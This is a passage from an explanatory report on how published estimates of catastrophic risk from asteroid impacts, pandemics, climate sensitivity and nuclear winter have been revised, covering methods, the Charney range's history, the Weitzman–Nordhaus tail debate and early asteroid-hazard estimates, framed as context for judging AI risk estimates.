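# How estimates of catastrophic risk from climate change, asteroids, nuclear winter and pandemics have changed, and what that record says about AI estimates

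## What a catastrophic risk estimate is and why it can change

A catastrophic risk estimate is a number or range for how likely a very large disaster is or how much harm it would do. For more than forty years, scientists have published such estimates for asteroid impacts, pandemics, the worst outcomes of climate change, and nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Many of these estimates have since changed. Researchers and forecasters now publish probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check those probabilities against past events. But estimates for the older hazards have a long history of revisions, which can help in judging how much weight a new estimate deserves.

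The published numbers do not all measure the same thing. Risk analysts separate the chance of an event from the loss it would cause. If an event E causes a loss, and there is no loss without it, then, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the standard identity:

expected loss = P(E) × (average loss if E happens)

Some well-known figures are estimates of P(E). Others are estimates of the loss, and climate scientists' most quoted number is neither.

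### Four kinds of figure

Asteroid risk is usually given as a frequency, the number of impacts expected per year. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million asteroids and comets on orbits that bring them near Earth. Over 150 simulated years, three hit Earth, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. They multiplied this by the roughly 22,800 real objects they infer to be larger than 140 metres, and got 9.1 in 100,000 per year, or about one impact every 11,000 years. Because the estimate is based on only three impacts, one fewer would have lowered it to 6 in 100,000 per year, and one more would have raised it to 12 in 100,000. The frequency covers impacts anywhere on Earth, including those over open ocean that kill nobody.

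Epidemics vary in size, so an estimate of how often they occur has to specify a minimum size. The natural measure is an exceedance probability, the chance that an event of at least a given size occurs in a given period. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For the 182 whose duration and death toll are known, they measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. They then fitted a curve to the share of epidemics that exceed each intensity. At the severe end of the curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. They calculate an annual probability of 0.25% for an epidemic at least as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920, assuming outbreaks are as common as they were from 2000 to 2019.

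Equilibrium climate sensitivity is a different sort of quantity, a physical parameter with one true value that scientists do not know exactly. Somerville (2025), in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, defines it as the warming to expect, once the climate has settled, from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, put the best estimate at 3 °C in its 2021 assessment, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. So the panel leaves up to a 10% chance that the true value lies outside 2 to 5 °C, and the range does not show how much of that chance is at the dangerous upper end. The panel also grades its confidence in the evidence on a separate scale, under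 rules that go back to *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). It has high confidence in the 2 °C end and only medium confidence in the 5 °C end. To get from these figures to a probability of catastrophe, an analyst also has to forecast emissions and judge what a given warming would do to people.

Most nuclear winter figures are conditional severities, meaning that they estimate how bad the outcome would be if a war happened. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, sets out four wars for modellers to start from, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee gives no probability for any of them. It traces the effects of detonations through fires and soot in the upper atmosphere to cooling, crops and economies, and concludes that uncertainty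 accumulates at every step. A modeller may therefore predict a severe famine after the 2,000-warhead war without estimating how likely that war is.

### From a year to a century

Annual probabilities look small, and readers often meet them beside figures for a lifetime or a century. The conversion is short. If the chance of an event in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. If p stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one event is

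1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 100, this gives 0.0009995, or about 1 in 1,000. For small risks the answer is close to n times p, but for larger ones this shortcut overstates the risk. Marani and colleagues estimate a 1 in 209 chance per year of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and quarantines. Over a 100-year lifetime, the shortcut gives 48%, while the formula gives 38%, the figure they published.

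The assumption that p is constant is often the weak point. If outbreaks of new diseases became three times as common, the lifetime figure would be 76%. The formula can also convert a risk over a century into an annual risk, but this relies on the same assumption. A 10% chance over a century equals about 1 in 950 a year if the risk is constant, but almost all of that 10% may come from two or three decades.

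### How researchers produce the estimates

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and related disasters. They found no best method, and every technique they graded did poorly on at least one of rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and practical value.

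The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count past events and divide by the years of record. This works for frequent events, but the count for a rare event is often zero, which is a poor estimate. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.004 probability of striking each year, a century of records will contain no strike about two times in three. Beard and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to count near misses as well.

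A record with no events can still support an upper limit on risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes wiped out the species at a constant rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they rule out any higher rate. They also model the bias that arises because people can only look back on a past that their ancestors survived, and find that it usually shifts the limit very little. The exception is a model in which a species needs a fixed, very long time before it can do science, which they think is implausible. Their limit covers only dangers that early humans also faced, so it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which are too new to have a long record of survival.

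Where the record is thin, scientists can calculate from physics. Beard and colleagues rate the adaptation of large scientific models highly for rigour and for handling uncertainty. Such a model can describe an event that has never occurred, as long as its physics still holds under untested conditions. That assumption is safe for the orbit of an asteroid but much less safe for the smoke of a hundred burning cities. Most large climate models were also built to get the central outcome right. Catastrophic results appear as outliers among the runs, and specialists disagree over whether an outlier is a sign of real danger or a fault in the model.

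Engineers use a fault tree to estimate the failure rate of a system that has never failed. They put the disaster at the top and work backwards through the things that would have to go wrong. They multiply the probabilities of two failures if both must happen together, and roughly add them if either would be enough. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. If one power cut can disable both, the true figure may be close to 1 in 100. The result is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Beard and colleagues cite two assessments of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, both of which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

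A fault tree also omits whatever the analysts who built it did not think of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the central limitation of risk analysis for advanced AI, since analysts can assign probabilities only to harms that somebody has already described. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that, even for scenarios that have been described, analysts have few systematic ways to assign a probability.

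The remaining method is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. Some versions give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. Other versions rely on superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, though Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' accuracy fell markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead. For an event without precedent, elicitation can show what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but not whether their estimates are accurate, because there are no past outcomes to check them against. In the review, 45% of sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

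### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these methods share a problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put into a formula. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. A risk report supplies only P(X|A).

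Suppose that a report finds a probability of one in a billion, and that it looks so solid that a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. The reader also needs a value for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues set this at one in a thousand too. The sum is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the report's own result hardly matters any more.

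An error rate of one in a thousand is not a harsh assumption about scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Specialists call this structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the model itself is right rather than about the numbers that go into it. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found signs of it across the sciences. In 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, very large disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common as the stated margins of error implied.

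Against that background, some published probabilities look odd, because no human chain of reasoning is reliable enough to support them. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

The method's main weakness is that there is rarely any evidence for P(X|not A). If that probability were one in a million in the example above, instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument also does not always mean that the danger is greater. An analysis for an earlier American collider had bounded the risk at 2 in a billion a year. After the machine had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument ignored survivorship, the fact that only people on surviving planets can assess the risk. Their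 corrected bound was less than one in a trillion.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Further independent arguments help, since all of them would have to be wrong at once. For moderate probabilities, Ord and colleagues consider the correction trivial, something like 10% becoming 10.001%. The correction is that small only if the argument is very probably sound. If an estimate of 10% rests on reasoning that has an even chance of being wrong, the formula allows anything from 5% to 55%, depending on P(X|not A), the probability of X if the reasoning is wrong.

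### Four reasons for a revision

An estimate can change because knowledge changed while the danger stayed the same. When an astronomer tracks a new asteroid and finds that it will miss Earth, the estimated risk falls even though the asteroid's path has not changed. A datable observation, a better calculation or the correction of a specific error is a sign of this kind of revision, and the evidence is stronger if other groups using different methods revised their estimates in the same direction. The revision also applies to earlier years, because the asteroid was never going to hit and the old estimate was therefore too high then as well.

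If the hazard itself changed, the old estimate can still be right for its own time. Marani and colleagues use the same severity curve throughout, but they put the annual chance of an epidemic like that of 1918 at 1.1% for the years around 1918 and 0.25% for recent years, because outbreaks became less frequent. A measured change in the world, such as in the number of outbreaks or warheads, is evidence that the hazard changed. An estimate can also change because both the hazard and the methods changed. The IPCC raised its estimate of past warming between its 2013 and 2021 reports. About 0.19 °C of the increase was further warming, and the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* attributes roughly another 0.1 °C to better methods and data.

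Sometimes an estimate changes because the question has changed, and the old answer would still stand. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, stresses that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. For example, the 38% lifetime figure is for an epidemic with the death rate that COVID-19 might have reached unchecked. For the death rate it did reach, Marani and colleagues estimate one such epidemic every 59 years, or an 82% chance over a century. The probability also depends on the time horizon and on the endpoint, such as a billion deaths or extinction. Readers can detect a change of question by comparing the definitions and restating both figures on the same terms. If the figures then agree, the change did not come from new knowledge about the hazard.

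Social pressure is the hardest cause to establish. It includes pressure from institutions, incentives, politics and publicity, and it can prevent changes as well as produce them. In anchoring, for example, researchers keep a new estimate close to an old one because the old one is established. Beard and colleagues report that infectious-disease experts gave one researcher their views on extreme pandemics but would not let him quote them, because they feared damage to their reputations. A difference between private and public answers is therefore one sign of social pressure. Another is an estimate that changes after a political controversy without new data, or that stays the same after the data have changed.

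A stable estimate is, by itself, only weak evidence of anchoring. Estimates of how often an asteroid larger than about 140 metres hits Earth were 4.6 in 100,000 a year in 1958 and 4 in 100,000 a year in 2021. Nugent and colleagues' simpler explanation for that agreement is that the objects astronomers found early on were a fair sample of the rest.

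## Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2013, a fixed range with a growing upper tail

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 5 to 6 °C. In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could rely on early predictions of warming. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days that July and put equilibrium climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the range from which most later discussion started. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range.

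### How the Charney committee reached its range

*Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) made two estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The simpler one starts from the extra heat that the doubling traps, about 4 watts per square metre. If nothing else changed, the planet would radiate about 4 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming, so 1 °C would restore the balance. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which halves the extra heat lost per degree and doubles the warming to 2 °C. Melting snow and ice also expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. With that included, the committee put the heat loss at 1.7 ± 0.8 watts per square metre per degree, which makes the warming about 2.4 °C, with a range of 1.6 to 4.5 °C. Although the error in the heat loss is symmetric, the range extends 2.1 °C above the likely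 value and only 0.8 °C below it.

The committee relied mainly on its other estimate, which drew on five results from three-dimensional models of the atmosphere. Three came from Syukuro Manabe's group at a government laboratory in Princeton (about 3, 3 and 2 °C) and two from James Hansen's group at NASA (3.5 and 3.9 °C). Only one of the five had been published, and the committee learned of two through personal communication.

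The models differed in how high storm clouds could carry moisture and in where the edge of the snow and ice lay. From these differences, the committee judged that Manabe's models probably warmed too little and Hansen's too much. It therefore took 2 °C from Manabe's results as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs as an upper bound. It then lowered the lower bound by only 0.5 °C, because it had found no strong process that would reduce the warming, and raised the upper bound by 1 °C, because the effect of high clouds was so uncertain. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C as the most probable value.

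Charney and colleagues called the model bounds "at best informed guesses" and attached no probability to the final range. Their summary describes the ±1.5 °C as a "probable error", which in older statistics means an interval with an even chance of containing the true value, but they neither defined the term nor calculated such an interval.

### The range in later assessments

The National Academies re-examined the committee's conclusions in 1982 and found no reason to change them substantially. The IPCC, founded in 1988, then adopted the range.

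| Assessment | Range | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | "Likely" |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 °C | "Likely"; less than 10% below 1.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | "Likely"; less than 5% below 1 °C and less than 10% above 6 °C |

The best estimate changed more than the range did. The IPCC lowered it from 3 to 2.5 °C in 1990 and restored it to 3 °C in 2007. In 2013 the IPCC gave no best estimate, because the different kinds of evidence no longer supported a single value.

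In 2007 the panel raised the lower end of the range because newer models and studies of past climate made very low values hard to defend. In 2013 it lowered it back to 1.5 °C. By then researchers had longer records of air and ocean temperatures, and new estimates of how strongly human emissions were heating the planet. Several calculations from those records gave a sensitivity of around 2 °C, well below what most models gave. Both changes look like responses to new evidence, even though the second undid the first.

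The upper end, which matters more for catastrophic risk, stayed at 4.5 °C throughout. A "likely" range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it. *Call Off the Quest* (2007), by the climate scientists Myles Allen and David Frame, opens with this point. In its 2007 report, the IPCC said only that it could not exclude values substantially above 4.5 °C, although several researchers had already tried to calculate how likely such values were.

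### Why the calculations gave a long upper tail

One way to estimate sensitivity is from the warming that has already happened. Researchers compare it with the forcing, the net heating caused by human activity, after subtracting the heat that is still going into the oceans:

sensitivity = 3.7 × warming so far / (forcing − ocean heat uptake)

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the modern figure for the heat trapped by doubled carbon dioxide. The forcing is the hard part. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by a fairly well-known amount, but particles from burning fuel cool it by an amount that scientists knew only roughly. In 2007 the IPCC put the net forcing at 1.6 watts per square metre, with a range of 0.6 to 2.4.

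With round numbers for that period, 0.8 °C of warming and an ocean heat uptake of 0.6, the central forcing gives a sensitivity of 3 °C and the highest gives 1.6 °C. With the lowest forcing, the denominator is zero and the sensitivity is infinite. No climate scientist believed the sensitivity was infinite, but the example shows why the temperature record could rule out low values much more easily than high ones. If particles had offset most of the greenhouse warming, even a very sensitive climate would have warmed by only 0.8 °C.

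Most of the studies that followed produced estimates with a long upper tail. *Using the past to constrain the future* (2012), a review of this work, found that many of the 90% ranges were about 3 °C wide and some were much wider, with the upper limit especially uncertain. Large collections of model runs had let researchers calculate probabilities but had not narrowed the ranges.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, offered a more general explanation, based on the arithmetic of feedbacks. Without feedbacks, doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. If feedbacks supply a fraction f of the final warming, then

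warming = 1.2 + f × warming

which can be rearranged as

warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Roe and Baker took 0.65 as a typical average for f in climate models, with a standard deviation of 0.13. At f = 0.65 the warming is 1.2/0.35, or about 3.4 °C. Raising f by one standard deviation, to 0.78, adds about 2 °C, for a warming of 5.5 °C. Lowering it by the same amount, to 0.52, removes only 0.9 °C, for a warming of 2.5 °C. The same arithmetic explains why the Charney committee got a lopsided range from its simple estimate.

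If the errors in f follow a normal distribution, the formula gives a 26% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C and a 12% chance that it exceeds 6 °C, but only a 3% chance that it is below 2 °C. As f approaches 1, the calculated sensitivity goes to infinity, which would mean runaway warming. Roe and Baker regarded that as unphysical, and only a small part of the distribution lies there.

Roe and Baker also argued that better research would do little to shorten the tail. If scientists halved the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C would stay between 18% and 20%, because probability would shift into that range from above 8 °C. The chance of exceeding 8 °C would fall from 16% to 2%. A further cut in the standard deviation, to 0.065, would lower the chance of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C to about 10%. Their pessimism therefore depends on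 how precisely scientists can ever measure f. Clouds were the main obstacle. In one set of models that Roe and Baker used, clouds supplied about a quarter of the total feedback but more than half of the variance.

The long tail also depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors in f are symmetric, which is plausible for a sum of several separately estimated feedbacks but not necessarily true. The second is that f stays the same as the planet warms. Roe and Baker made a preliminary check of the second assumption and found that the changes in f they could calculate would need to be about 25 times as large to remove the skew. They expected the next IPCC range to be much like the 2007 range, as the 2013 range turned out to be.

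### Sensitivities up to 11.5 °C from one model

Until 2005, the very high values had come from statistical estimates but not from any full climate model. Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005), in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*, then found some using a version of the British Met Office's model. More than 90,000 members of the public had signed up to run it on their home computers when the machines were idle.

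The researchers varied six settings that control clouds and rain, such as how fast ice falls and how readily cloud water turns to rain. Specialists had supplied two or three plausible values for each. Every run simulated 15 years to calibrate the ocean, 15 years of present-day climate and 15 years with doubled carbon dioxide, and the researchers extrapolated the final warming from the last phase. They analysed 2,578 runs, removed duplicates and unstable runs, and averaged those with identical settings, which left 414 versions of the model. They also set aside six that cooled because of a known fault in the simplified ocean.

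The sensitivities of the remaining versions ran from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most were near 3.4 °C, the value for the unaltered model, but 4.2% were above 8 °C. Stainforth and colleagues compared each version's simulation of today's climate with observed temperature, air pressure, rainfall and heat flows. All of the versions did about as well as other leading models, so the team had no grounds for rejecting the extreme ones.

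The 4.2% is a share of model versions, not a probability, and it depends on which settings the researchers chose to vary. When they left out all the versions with a changed entrainment coefficient, which governs how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds, none of the remaining versions had a sensitivity above 8 °C. They said they could not offer an objective probability distribution. The experiment showed for the first time that a realistic-looking model could have a very high sensitivity, but it did not provide a way to estimate how likely such a sensitivity is in the real climate.

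### The dispute over prior assumptions

Most researchers used Bayesian statistics to get a probability from observations. They started with a prior, a distribution of what they believed before seeing the data, and gave more weight to the values that fit the data well. Many wanted a neutral starting point, so they chose a flat prior, in which every sensitivity between 0 and some upper limit is equally probable.

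In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, the climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves argued that this choice was far from neutral, because a flat prior from 0 to 20 °C gives a 70% probability to values above 6 °C before any data are considered. Hardly any climate scientist would have defended that belief. A prior that is flat in one quantity may also not be flat in another. For sensitivities between 1.2 and 20 °C, a flat prior on sensitivity puts 74% of the probability above 6 °C, while a flat prior on the feedback fraction f puts only 15% there.

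With good data the prior would soon stop mattering, but the observations did little to constrain high values. Suppose that the data fit every sensitivity above 6 °C equally badly, with one-twentieth of the weight of the best-fitting value, and that the total weight below 6 °C equals that of a 3 °C range at full weight. A flat prior that stops at 10 °C then gives a 6% chance of exceeding 6 °C. Extending the prior to 20 °C raises that chance to 19%, so the researcher's choice of where to stop triples the result with no change in the data.

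In a 2011 paper, Annan and Hargreaves replaced the flat prior with ones based on expert opinion, including one with a long upper tail. Many earlier studies had put the chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C at more than 5%. With the new priors, sensitivity had only a 5% chance of exceeding about 4 °C. They suggested that the IPCC could reasonably put the chance of a value below 4.5 °C at 95%.

An expert prior can make an estimate too confident, because experts have usually seen some of the data already and an analyst may count the same evidence twice. Annan and Hargreaves had themselves pointed out this danger. In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), the climate scientist Judith Curry argued that models left out too much for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability from them, and that a firm upper limit might give economists false comfort. Her objection applies to estimates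 with long tails as much as to those with short ones. It supports saying that the probability of a very high sensitivity is unknown, not that it is high.

Part of the upper tail therefore came from a statistical convention, the flat prior. Annan and Hargreaves have the stronger argument about flat priors, because a probability should not triple when an analyst moves an arbitrary cut-off. But observations constrained sensitivity only weakly, and removing the flat prior did not change that. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) later showed that the problem was wider, since many estimates that stated no prior had implicitly used one.

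### Whether the tail should decide climate policy

The economist Martin Weitzman took the published tails at face value and asked what they meant for policy. In a cost-benefit analysis, an economist multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. This works well if the probability of extreme outcomes falls faster than their cost rises. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this condition may not hold for climate change.

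Weitzman's argument starts from the fact that analysts have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, which are least informative about events outside past experience. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the distribution a fat tail, in which probability falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of an extra unit then becomes infinite, and the ordinary calculation breaks down. He called this result the dismal theorem.

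Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change by putting a very large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation. The amount society should spend then depends heavily on that value and on how far into the tail the analyst looks. Weitzman thought both could matter more than the discount rate, which economists had mostly been arguing about.

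His climate numbers were rougher than the theorem. He took 22 studies cited by the IPCC in 2007, found the sensitivity that each gave a 5% chance of exceeding, and averaged these to get 7 °C. Looking over the same studies, he put the chance of exceeding 10 °C at about 1%. He then included the carbon that warming would release from thawing soils and other natural stores, which a published estimate suggested would add 0.067 to the feedback fraction, f. In the formula 1.2/(1 − f), this raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded these to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, about two centuries ahead.

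Those percentages measure something different from the IPCC's range, which leaves out most of the carbon that warming itself would release, so they don't show a sudden rise in the estimated danger. Weitzman called the percentages "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, set them out in a simpler model. Let c be consumption, and suppose that near zero its probability density is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Let the loss of welfare grow as c^(1 − α), where α measures aversion to risk. The probability-weighted loss is then proportional to

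c^(k + 1 − α)

and the total stays finite as c approaches zero only if α is less than k + 2. With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5 it is finite. With α = 3.5 and k = 1 it is not. So a fat tail alone is not enough to produce an infinite loss.

Nordhaus also found the assumption about welfare unrealistic. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit, but people don't behave that way or think that governments should.

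He objected to combining the climate studies by averaging their 5% levels. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the average of their upper limits is far above the limit calculated from all the observations together. His objection is correct for independent studies, but many of these studies relied on the same temperature record, so treating them as fully independent would make the tail too short.

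He then used an Antarctic ice core to look for an upper limit. Over 400,000 years, temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together. Corrected for stronger warming near the poles, the relationship corresponds to about 11 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. The true sensitivity should be lower, because part of the relationship comes from warming releasing carbon dioxide. Nordhaus proposed cutting off the distribution at about 12 °C, which rules out an infinite expected loss.

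With the cut-off, the theorem no longer holds, but much of the practical worry remains, since warming of even 8 °C could be catastrophic. Nordhaus allowed for this by distinguishing strong tail dominance, in which the sum never converges, from a weaker kind, in which it converges but the tail still contributes much of it. He found no sign of the strong kind in economic history either, because declines in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 had a tail too thin to produce it at normal levels of risk aversion. But those losses were within single countries, and many came from wars and swings in commodity prices, so they are weak evidence about a change that would affect every country at once.

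Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the theorem's technical form. Nordhaus has the stronger case on the infinite loss, but the criticism does not refute Weitzman's more modest claim that an analysis which ignores the tail may miss most of the expected damage. The amount missed depends on the tail probabilities, which Annan and Hargreaves had shown to be partly a product of the prior.

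### Why the range stayed where it was

The range in the official assessments barely moved while the published tails grew. In 1998 the Dutch researcher Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues offered a sociological explanation. They argued that the range worked as an anchor, giving scientists and policymakers a shared, stable number, and that it could stay fixed because its meaning could change. Lahn's chapter *Boundary Objects*, a later account of their work, describes climate sensitivity as a particularly stable example of a boundary object, an idea that different groups can use together without understanding it in quite the same way.

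The meaning of the range did change. In 1979 it covered the results of two groups' models plus a margin for error. By 1990 it was a judgement about a larger collection of models. In 2001, after van der Sluijs and colleagues published, the IPCC called the same range "likely", making it a statement of probability.

The IPCC's reasoning in 1990 is good evidence for anchoring. The models it reviewed gave sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, and British researchers had produced both extremes from a single model by changing how it represented clouds. The panel concluded that these results did not justify changing the previously accepted range. It started from the old range and asked whether to change it, rather than deriving a new one from the results. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) warned that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus similarly fixed expected outcomes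 in policymakers' minds and could lead the panel to exclude or play down extreme ones.

Another, less social explanation is that the Charney committee understated its uncertainty. It had five model results, mostly unpublished, and no estimate from the observed warming, and it chose its margins of 0.5 and 1 °C by judgement. A range that fully reflected the uncertainty in 1979 might well have been wider. If so, later scientists could learn a great deal and still arrive at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, because their evidence was coming to justify the confidence that the committee had assumed.

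If by "probable error" the committee meant an even chance that the true value lay within 1.5 °C of 3 °C, and if its errors followed a normal distribution, its "likely" range in the IPCC's sense would have been about 0.9 to 5.1 °C. On that reading, the IPCC's 2001 range was already narrower, although the printed numbers were the same. By 2013 the IPCC had also put limits on the probability of values below 1 °C and above 6 °C, for which the 1979 report had given no probabilities. A retrospective that shares the report's main title, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, judged many of the committee's findings still valid after thirty more years of research.

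The two explanations are compatible. Growing knowledge can explain why the old range survived so much testing, but not why the panel returned to exactly 1.5 °C in 2013 or why the upper end never moved by even half a degree. A preference for familiar round numbers probably contributed. Better evidence eventually outweighed the anchor, however, and the IPCC narrowed the range in 2021.

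## Asteroid impact from 1980 to 2026, a risk reduced by counting

Unlike climate scientists, astronomers can examine the sources of danger one at a time. Once they have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can work out whether it will hit Earth in the next hundred years. These checks account for much of the fall in the estimated risk from large asteroids since 1981.

Scientists knew long before 1980 that large objects sometimes hit Earth, but few treated this as a present danger. That year the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and their colleagues reported a thin layer of ancient clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had struck about 65 million years ago and caused the mass extinction that ended the dinosaurs. In 1991 geologists identified a crater in Mexico that was the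 right age and about 200 km across.

An impact of that size happens only about once in 100 million years. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) calculated in *The Impact Hazard* that even if it killed 5 billion people, the average would be 50 deaths a year. The present-day risk comes mainly from smaller asteroids, which are much more common. If dust from a 10 km asteroid could darken the whole planet, dust from a 2 km one might ruin a year's harvest, and few countries store enough food to last a year. Research on impact dust also soon influenced work on nuclear winter.

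### The estimate from the 1981 workshop

In July 1981 the geologist Eugene Shoemaker chaired a NASA workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on the danger of impacts. According to *Risk to Civilization*, a short conference paper by Chapman and Morrison, some members put the chance that an impact would destroy civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year. They thought it could conceivably be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million, so the top of their range was more than 3,000 times the bottom.

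The members had much better evidence about how often impacts happen than about what an impact would do to society. Craters on the Moon's dated plains record the average rate over about 3 billion years. Astronomers could also estimate the current rate from the asteroids they had seen, although they knew of only 18 near Earth. Nobody had seen an impact large enough to threaten civilisation.

Accounts differ on how far the Alvarez hypothesis prompted the workshop. Chapman and Morrison's paper describes the hypothesis as part of the motivation. Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) traces the workshop to a NASA advisory retreat in June 1980 and to an astronomer's campaign for a search telescope, and reports no evidence that the Alvarez work informed the NASA study. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist and the hazard's main historian, helped to produce the Snowmass estimate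 and later campaigned for a survey, so he has a stake in how this history is told.

NASA never published the workshop's report. One member worried that it would encourage governments to put nuclear weapons in space, which contributed to the delay. But after interviewing several of those involved, Chapman concluded that the report went unpublished mainly because Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished it. The workshop's findings reached general readers in 1989, in a book by Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison.

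### How a rate becomes a personal risk

In 1990 a committee of the US Congress told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids. NASA's report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), estimated that the smallest asteroid that could cause a global catastrophe was between 1 and 2 km wide. In a 1994 *Nature* paper, Chapman and Morrison used this estimate to calculate the risk of death from an impact. Their 1993 chapter with the psychologist Paul Slovic explains the same approach in more detail.

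The calculation needs three inputs. One is the threshold, the energy at which an impact starts to have global effects. Morrison and colleagues set it at 500,000 megatons of TNT, which corresponds to a stony asteroid between 1.5 and 2 km wide. The second is how often an impact at least that large occurs, which they put at once in 500,000 years. The last is the share of people it would kill, about a quarter. The annual risk to one person is then

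(1 / 500,000) × (1 / 4) = 1 / 2,000,000

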